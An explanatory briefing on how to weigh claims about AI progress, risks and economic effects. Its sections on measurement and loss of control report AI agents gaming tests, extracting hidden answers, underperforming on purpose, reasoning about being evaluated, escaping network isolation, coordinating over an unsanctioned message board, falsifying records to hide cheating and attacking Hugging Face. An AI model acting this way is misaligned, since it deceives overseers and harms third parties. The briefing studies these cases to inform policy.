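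In June 2026, METR could not reliably measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. It exploited bugs in the test environment, and on one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It would not endorse any of the three figures. An official who heard only one of them, without knowing how cheating was scored, would have learned very little about the model.

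The AI Futures Project has called the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. That may well be right, but METR's public page records no new measurement after May 2026, so the Panel's July chart relied on a measure that had already reached its limit. In November METR published a review of public models by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which also concluded that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult.

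### Other ways a score can mislead

Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a public test. A model that has memorised the answers will score well but fail on similar questions. Test makers respond by keeping their questions secret, but outsiders then have to trust whoever runs the test.

A model may also be able to tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers can measure it by mixing records of both and asking the model to sort them. A model with this ability might behave better than usual during a test, which would make it look safer than it is, or fail on purpose, which would hide a dangerous skill. The Panel warned that a model could fail on purpose on human instructions or by its own choice. Deliberate failure makes progress look slower than it is, and a new model that stops failing on purpose would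 look like a sudden jump. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment. It added that it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

The gap between tests and ordinary work is probably the most important for economic claims. A good test task has a clear goal, needs no colleagues and comes with a program that can mark the answer. Most jobs are messier. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. One newer benchmark, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, grades a change to a program on whether the people who maintain the program would accept it. The best score in Anthropic's comparison of November 2026 was 49.1%, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.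 (Controlled trials of productivity come closer still to real work.)

### The Panel's July report, checked in December

Later events can test an assessment too, because it contains claims about the world. By December 2026, five months after the Panel's report came out, events had supported some parts of it much more than others.

The Panel's assessment of mathematics became the most outdated. It credited AI with "expert-level reasoning in mathematics and science", citing gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, which had come earlier than many experts predicted. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that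 Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

By November, "expert-level" was too low a description, because generations of experts had failed to prove the hypothesis. None of the Panel's three benchmarks could have shown the change. Even a perfect score on FrontierMath would only show that a system can solve problems whose answers somebody already knows.

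The Panel also listed "complex or multi-step projects" among the limitations of AI. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. The company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents did the work in 24 days under the direction of its staff. GitHub rebuilt the program behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer, supported by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The limitation no longer holds in general, though it may still hold for projects that nobody supervises or whose results no computer can check. The Panel's forecast that agents would soon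 complete programming tasks of days or weeks looks more accurate, and if anything too cautious.

Its warning about reliability has held up. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9%. One success is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something, but a delegate needs the number of attempts to judge how often AI succeeds.

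The mathematics results don't affect the other AI limitations the Panel listed, such as weak performance in many languages and trouble with physical systems. Its statements about poor measurement are also still almost entirely current. But its account of the upper limit of what AI could do went out of date within months, and the evidence behind its charts, which ended in spring 2026, will be a year old when the next annual report appears. An assessment body could reduce this problem by printing beside each stated limit the model, the month of the evidence, and the kind of result that would overturn it. It could then correct a single entry in a thematic brief without waiting for the next report.

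### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The main dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* is whether AI is speeding up its own development. That claim needs separate evidence, because faster progress by itself does not show that AI is the cause. Models also improve because companies buy more chips and hire more people.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, which they call experimental research taste. They gave each model eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model chose the experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out on a single chip with a budget of 40 hours of chip time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same rules, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard.

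The main result is a "compute multiplier", which is 2 if the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needs 20. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. For frontier models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

However, the final scores show no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and measured only the quality of the end result, they found a doubling time of 14.6 months throughout, which should be reported alongside the three-month figure. Both findings can be true if newer models reach the expert's level much sooner but do not surpass it by a correspondingly larger margin.

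The error range on the 2.3 is also wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, and the steep trend covers less than a year of releases. The problems have quick feedback and answers that are easy to check, and someone else had already chosen them. Choosing what to work on may be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

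Small differences in the estimated trend change forecasts a lot. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive because it assumes that eight problems on one chip are representative of research inside a frontier company.

Records from inside a company would be better evidence, and METR has now seen some. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR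 analysed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. It is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, so Lewis's objection about units fully applies to it.

METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is more confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't check either judgement properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, as they disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's assessment is moderately good evidence that the feedback loop has begun, but weak evidence of how strong it is.

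Figures about code are easier to get but less informative. The Panel cited a report that AI writes 75% of developers' new code, and Anthropic has reported an eightfold rise in the code that its contributors produce. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa estimated how much an eightfold rise in code might increase research output. Research also involves reading, thinking and waiting for results, which AI may not speed up. In the simplest version of Kwa's model, if coding was half of the work, research output per person rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This result changes little under different assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. But it assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old code, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Even under those assumptions, AI progress would speed up by less than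 2.8 times if experiments have to wait for chips.

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them need a similar discount. In METR's survey of AI use, published in May 2026, the median respondent said AI tools made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high.

### Questions to ask about any claim of pace

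Delegates can ask the following questions without technical training, and a speaker who knows the evidence should be able to answer most of them in a sentence each.

- What did somebody measure, on which model, and in what month? If the answer is more than about six months old, ask what newer models have done since.
- Does the figure describe success half the time or nearly every time, and how many attempts stand behind the best example?
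- How many of the test's tasks are as long or as hard as the work that the claim is about?
- Could the model have seen the answers, recognised the test or cheated, and how did the testers score the attempts where it did?
- How wide is the error range, and how far does the result move if the analyst starts the trend at a different date or changes the set of tasks?
- Does another measure, in a different unit, show the same change?
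- Is the claim about scores, about the speed of research inside a company, or about work in the wider economy? Evidence for the first is plentiful, and a speaker who moves from it to the third should explain each step.
- Who has seen the underlying data, and who decided what the rest of us may see?
- If the claim is a forecast, what result by what date would show that it was wrong?

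## How can a claim about a future danger be tested?

Anyone can check a forecast about the pace of AI once its date arrives. A claim about catastrophe needs to be tested before the harm occurs, so researchers break the claim into steps and look for evidence on each one.

Loss of control, for example, is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. For this to become a disaster, an AI agent has to pursue something its developers did not intend and get past the safeguards around it, people have to fail to stop it in time, and the damage has to be severe and hard to undo. By late 2026 there was good evidence that agents sometimes pursue unintended goals and get past weak safeguards, but nobody had seen one cause severe and lasting damage.

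### Six kinds of evidence

The table ranks the evidence by how directly it bears on whether a harm will happen in practice.

| Rank | Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Incidents on real systems | This chain of events can happen outside a simulation | How often it happens, and whether a much worse version could |
| 2 | Studies of how far AI helps a novice | AI does or does not change what people manage to do | What newer models or more skilled people could do |
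| 3 | Capability tests | A model can do a dangerous task under stated conditions | Whether it would succeed against alert defenders |
| 4 | Laboratory demonstrations | A model sometimes does harmful things that nobody asked for | How often it does so in ordinary use |
| 5 | Comparison with other technologies | Which safeguards have worked elsewhere | Whether AI is similar enough |
| 6 | Theoretical argument | Which steps would lead to disaster | How likely each step is |

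Theory comes last because a clever person can construct a plausible route to almost any outcome, but an assessment still needs it because no other evidence deals directly with systems nobody has built yet. For example, in the Scientific Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Yoshua Bengio repeated the argument that loss of control requires three conditions: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The argument contains no numbers. An assessor who gave each condition a 50% chance and multiplied them would get 12.5%, but multiplying is only correct if the conditions are independent. A more capable agent is better at finding gaps in its environment. If capability raised the chance of a usable gap to 90%, the answer would be 22.5%. A delegate who is given a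 figure like this should ask for the assumptions behind it, because it depends entirely on them.

Comparisons with other industries help more with choosing safeguards than with estimating probabilities. In the same press release, Panel member Qinghua Lu pointed to aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, where people report accidents, outsiders check the work and several safeguards back one another up. She added that these practices may not be enough for more capable agents. An airline can learn from an old accident because many aircraft of the same design are still flying, whereas AI companies replace their best models every few months.

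Laboratory demonstrations show what a model does when testers give it an opportunity to misbehave. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, found unsanctioned behaviour by agents during a routine cyber test of seven models, in 122 runs on two simulated networks. In a separate simulation study from September 2026, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than the company's earlier models. The comparison with earlier models is the most useful part of that finding. An artificial test gives a poor estimate of how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use, but running several models through the same test can still show whether newer models do it more or less often. Even this comparison can mislead if newer models are better at recognising the test.

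### What the cyber range result supports

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI agents can attack safely. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest range the institute has used so far. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models had to find their own way in, because the institute had planted no weaknesses. In April, according to the institute, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average.

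Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate were 78%, it would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05), so its true rate on this range and under these conditions is probably higher.

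The test conditions limit what the result shows about real attacks. The testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not measure what a member of the public could do with the released version. No security team was watching the network, so the result also does not show whether the models would succeed against a company that would notice an intruder and respond. A setup error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result still matters for anyone who might run the model without its safeguards, including OpenAI, which had loosened safeguards for a test when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

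A test that models cannot yet pass is useful too, because it shows where their ability stops. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium and 39% on hard, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". A delegate who heard about only one of these tests might conclude from the cyber range that no network was safe, or from the Elite challenges that little had changed.

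### Does AI help a novice make a biological weapon?

Dario Amodei warned the Security Council about AI-made biological weapons, and France told it that AI makes dangerous biological expertise easier to obtain. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, but answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. To test the claim, researchers have to compare what people achieve with AI and without it, a difference they call "uplift".

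Two kinds of study have given very different answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that, in a study done entirely on computers, novices who used AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who did not (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices who used AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

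Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices with biology tasks. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models of the time from three companies, with safety filters turned off. The participants worked alone, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% of participants completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

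The trial was too small to show that AI gives no help. The percentages represent four people and five people, and a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of five individual tasks and tended to get further through the steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but it provides little evidence for or against a modest one.

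The usual explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing the work. In November 2026 scientists at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a research institute, reread the participants' conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, report that the models had often given wrong advice, and that 2026 models answer the same questions more accurately. If wrong advice held the novices back in 2025, repeating the trial with current models could produce a different result. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, go further and argue that lack of laboratory experience was never a strong defence. The trial gives their argument some support, since five novices finished the core tasks using only the internet.

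A government can reasonably conclude that the danger from novices was limited in 2025, but it has no comparable measurement for 2026. Neither study included trained biologists, who might gain more or less than novices, or measured how many people would want to build such a weapon.

### The Scientific Panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in

The strongest evidence on loss of control so far is the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI made it the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September 2026. According to the brief, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July. They also communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and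 compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel uses words such as "cheat" and "goal" as shorthand for observable behaviour, without implying that the agents have humanlike minds.

The Panel relied on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an outside investigation rather than investigating the incident itself. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was behind it, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own test was responsible (Willison, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, 2026). On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

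METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside check on the companies' accounts. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files agents had exchanged. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

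The investigation concentrated on one week in July and did not cover the earlier incidents in training. METR took no payment for the work, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they described those agents as "often-unreliable". The report is therefore strong evidence for the main events, which left many traces, and weaker evidence for exact counts or for why individual agents acted as they did.

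Early accounts of the motive needed correction. In July, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the agent broke in to obtain hidden answers to the test. In August, METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. An international body that published an assessment in the first week would have got the motive wrong.

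The Panel concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and conceal what they do, and that stopping this activity does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. It declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and it made no recommendations. That restraint was right, because one incident can show that something is possible but not how often it will happen. The press release was less careful when it stated that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". OpenAI had loosened its safeguards for the test, so the result is only weak evidence of how stronger safeguards would perform.

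The incident seems to have changed what the Panel was willing to discuss. In May, the month the agents began to misbehave, The Millennium Project (2026) published a note in which Bengio complained that Panel members were pushing back against more hypothetical risks. He expected the Panel to mention deception by AI but not its possible consequence, loss of control. Four months later, the title of the press release included the phrase "loss of control".

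### Misaligned goals or poor security?

Experts who accept the same account of events still disagree about what went wrong. Bengio emphasises misaligned goals. He said in the press release that the three conditions for loss of control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory", and that this raises serious questions about how companies train agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, expressed a similar personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, where she called the incident "a major warning shot".

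Other experts see a failure of ordinary security. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the agent had "not gone rogue" but had cheated at the job it was given. Stephen Casper of Harvard said OpenAI appeared to have isolated and monitored the test poorly. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta, thought the company should have cut the test off from the outside world. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make this case most fully in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the Panel treated corporate misconduct as a technical mystery, and that holding the company legally liable would be a better response than searching for technical fixes.

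The two explanations are compatible, because poor isolation explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. The Panel gave both in its press release, calling neglected basic security the "immediate lesson" and misaligned goals the graver concern. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but did not claim that the model had developed malicious goals of its own.

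To explain why the agents tried, Tucker and colleagues argue that a harmful shortcut is the logical route when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces few rules. METR's findings fit this account. Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had received tasks that the test's makers had unintentionally made impossible to complete.

METR also found evidence that is harder to explain this way. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and they joined in anyway. Tucker and colleagues warn against treating such text as a record of motives, because a language model produces whatever is plausible given its training and the situation. That is a good reason to give less weight to any single quotation, but it does not remove the evidence from actions, such as the falsified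 entries, all small in scale, that METR found in roughly 7% of the records it evaluated. Concealment makes a system harder to supervise whether or not the system has anything like an intention to conceal.

The disagreement matters for policy because it affects how long a fix will last. If poor security was the only cause, better isolation and monitoring should solve the problem. If training also produces agents that look for ways around their restrictions, those measures will need to keep improving as the agents do. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

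### Why the same incident leaves experts apart

Probability theory explains how two reasonable people can both learn from the same incident and yet disagree more than before. Suppose one hypothesis is that current training often produces agents that will work around their restrictions even in a well-run test. The rival hypothesis is that agents do this only when the developer has set up the test badly. Suppose also that an incident like the one in July is three times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

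Bayes' rule gives the size of the update:

odds after = odds before × 3

A reader who began at 10% had odds of 1 to 9. These become 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. A reader who began at 50% had odds of 1 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or 75%. Both readers have become more worried, but the gap between them has grown from 40 percentage points to 50. More incidents that provide equally strong evidence would eventually bring their estimates together.

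| Independent incidents | Reader who began at 10% | Reader who began at 50% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 21 |

Incidents are stronger evidence when they are independent of each other. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face shared a message board and a test, so they count as close to one observation. Incidents at several companies would count for more. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. Many of them may be much weaker evidence than the Hugging Face attack.

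Experts also disagree about whether the ratio is three. Someone who agrees with Tucker and colleagues could say that impossible tasks and poor isolation would have led to a break-in under either hypothesis. The ratio would then be close to one, and the incident should barely change anyone's view of training. Someone who agrees with Bengio would put the ratio higher, because researchers had seen misaligned goals before. Asking two experts for their ratios is often more useful than asking for their conclusions, because a ratio depends on details that others can investigate.

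Researchers could help test whether the set-up was to blame by giving the same agents tasks that they can complete, telling them plainly what is off limits, and isolating them properly. If the agents then stopped looking for ways out, that would support this explanation. If many of them kept trying, better security would probably be only part of the answer.

### How much a clean record is worth

Sceptics sometimes point out that AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. This is evidence in their favour, but its weight depends on how long people have been exposed to the risk and how large the claimed risk is.

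If the chance of disaster is 10% a year, the chance of getting through six months safely is about 95%. If it is 0.1% a year, the chance is almost 100%. A person who thought these two hypotheses equally likely should therefore lower the probability of the dangerous one from 50% to only about 49% after six safe months. Twenty years without disaster would lower it to 11%. A bolder claim becomes improbable much sooner if no disaster happens. For a hypothesis that disaster is 90% likely within a year, one safe year would lower the probability from 50% to 9%.

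The calculation for twenty years also assumes that the technology stays the same, but AI keeps changing. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, while its successors completed it every time. In February 2026 the institute estimated that frontier models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, the time horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year. A safe year with one model is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, especially where the danger depends on an ability that the older model lacked.

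An absence of known incidents may also be misleading. In June 2026 an outsider would have counted no incidents of this kind at OpenAI, although agents had been bypassing restrictions there since May. Companies hold most of the data, so a lack of reports from them doesn't show that their systems are safe. In its brief, the Panel sensibly neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

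### The case against alarming demonstrations

Critics make a serious argument that an alarming demonstration can reflect the researcher's setup more than the model. A researcher can give a model a goal, block every acceptable way of reaching it, turn off the safeguards and repeat the test until something dramatic happens. Headlines will then focus on what the model did. The result is weak evidence about ordinary use, where people give models reasonable tasks and safeguards are on. Tucker and colleagues add that such stories help AI companies by making a failure to test safely look like proof of a powerful product.

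The biology studies support this worry about transfer, since the large advantage that models gave novices on computer tasks mostly did not appear in the laboratory. A test can also understate a danger. In the computer study, models working alone often outperformed the novices using them, so people with more practice might have got more out of the same models.

Defenders of demonstrations reply that the aim is to show that a failure is possible, as when engineers load a bridge until it cracks. Rare behaviour also matters when a system is widely used. If an agent did something dangerous in one task out of 100,000, and people gave it ten million tasks a day, it would happen a hundred times a day. The contrived situations that critics object to can also arise by accident. While running a standard benchmark, OpenAI unintentionally gave agents impossible tasks and a way out of their test environment.

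That answers the charge that the situations are unrealistic, but it does not show how often they occur. The critics are right to ask how many cases there were in total. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so the 1,200 that used the message board were at most about 6% of them, and even that figure comes from one unusual test. Researchers who publish a demonstration could answer much of the criticism by reporting how many versions of the scenario they tried, how often the model misbehaved in each, and what it did when it had an honest way to finish the task.

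## How should claims about AI's benefits be weighed?

Claims about AI's benefits, like warnings about its risks, depend on a chain of steps, and people often present evidence for the first step as if it proved the last. The July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contains a small example. The Panel wrote in the body of the report that self-driving laboratories, which automate experiments, have produced more than ten times as much data in materials research. In the executive summary, this became "more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery". A laboratory can collect ten times the data without finding useful materials ten times as fast, and many ministers will read only the summary.

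People who promise economic benefits from AI usually treat four claims as one: AI lets people do a task faster, their employer gains, the economy grows, and the population is better off. Any of these can be true while the next is false. For instance, a company might save money on its call centre while its customers wait longer for help.

### Does AI make people faster?

The best-known trial is METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers brought 246 real tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of about five years. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with it.

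The trial was small and the tools are now old, so the 19% figure doesn't establish how AI affects programmers today. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had kept some tasks out of the trial so they wouldn't have to do them without AI, and those were probably tasks where AI helps a lot. Randomised trials of AI coding tools are getting harder to run because fewer programmers are willing to go without the tools.

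The gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually worked is the more lasting result. Much of the evidence for AI's benefits comes from asking users how much time they save, but in the first trial, people who had just done the work were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down. A speaker who promises large time savings should be able to say whether anyone timed the work.

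### Where the saved time goes

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024, from 11 occupations that chatbots should affect early, including software development, accounting and teaching. In workplaces where the employer encouraged staff to use chatbots, supplied one and gave training, 93% of workers had used a chatbot at work, and 19% said it saved them more than an hour a day.

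Even if these self-reported savings are accurate, they can be offset by new work that AI creates. About 85% of chatbot users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, some of which exist only because of AI. Roughly 35% of the new AI-related work consisted of reviewing AI output or handling ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported new work, mostly because their students were using one. A survey that measures only users' time savings would miss this extra work for teachers.

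This study cannot show whether the employers gained. The data on company finances stopped in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked at pay, hours and employment.

### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

The Panel's July report contrasted a relative fall in employment among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations with near-zero effects in Denmark. New versions of both studies have come out in 2026.

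In the United States, young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has fallen further behind. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to track employment in occupations ranked by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The same calculation on data up to July 2025 gave 15%.

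People who repeat the figure tend to omit the word "relative" and the age group. Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6% over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. The gap for young people opened mainly because employers hired fewer of them, not because of dismissals.

| | American study | Danish study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Payrolls covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month | Survey of 25,000 workers, linked to government records |
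| Comparison | More exposed occupations with less exposed ones | Chatbot adopters with similar non-adopters |
| Main outcomes | Number of people employed | Earnings, hours and workplace employment |
| Latest data | June 2026 | December 2024 |
| Main result | 19% relative shortfall at ages 22–25 | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours |

These results conflict much less than they seem. The American data run for another 18 months, during which AI agents improved enormously. Young workers also make up less than 10% of the American sample, and a 19% shortfall among 8% of a workforce would lower the total by only about 1.5%.

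In their Danish study, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but it was no greater at workplaces that had encouraged chatbot use than at those that had not. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring juniors, at least up to the end of 2024.

The Danish result does not rule out an effect from AI. If accounting firms all cut trainee posts because they expected AI to do the work soon, adopters and non-adopters would shrink together, and a comparison between them would show no difference. A cause unrelated to AI, such as damage to schooling during the pandemic, could produce the same pattern. The Panel was wrong to describe the result as "near-zero macroeconomic effects", because comparing adopters with non-adopters cannot detect an effect that reaches both.

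The American study also has weaknesses, which it acknowledges. Adjusting for the share of people in each occupation who have a degree halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, from 18 percentage points to 9. This result is hard to interpret. Graduates may be having a bad few years for other reasons, or the adjustment may remove part of AI's real effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach.

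The gap is also much smaller in a national survey, at 2 points between 2022 and 2024 compared with 13 in the payroll data, and the survey's margin of error includes zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. The evidence that young people have fallen behind in exposed office jobs is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for the economy as a whole is thin. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) states that the researchers "cannot yet answer that question definitively" when it comes to whether AI is the cause.

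The Danish update changed its emphasis more than its result. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, the earlier version by Humlum and Vestergaard, described the economic impacts as minimal. The update still finds no average effect on pay, but it highlights adopters who moved into new occupations, whose earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers. There are too few of them to move the average, and people who change jobs often do so for better pay, so this is only a lead to follow up. Neither study gives much support to companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs. The Scientific Panel warned that such claims are especially prone to "AI washing", meaning false or exaggerated statements about what AI can do.

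### Why economic forecasts are so far apart

The lowest forecast the Panel cites is that AI will add less than 1% to total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) over ten years. Intermediate forecasts are that GDP will be 5% to 7% higher after the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises roughly tenfold.

A low estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu is simple enough to redo by hand:

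gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that within ten years firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 4.6% of tasks, and that it would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of roughly 0.66%. An economist who expected firms to use AI for 20% of tasks and save 30% on each would get 6% from the same formula, which is in the intermediate range. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies of much weaker AI, so they look low at the end of 2026. But the share of tasks also depends on how quickly firms adopt AI, and capability tests are little help in predicting that.

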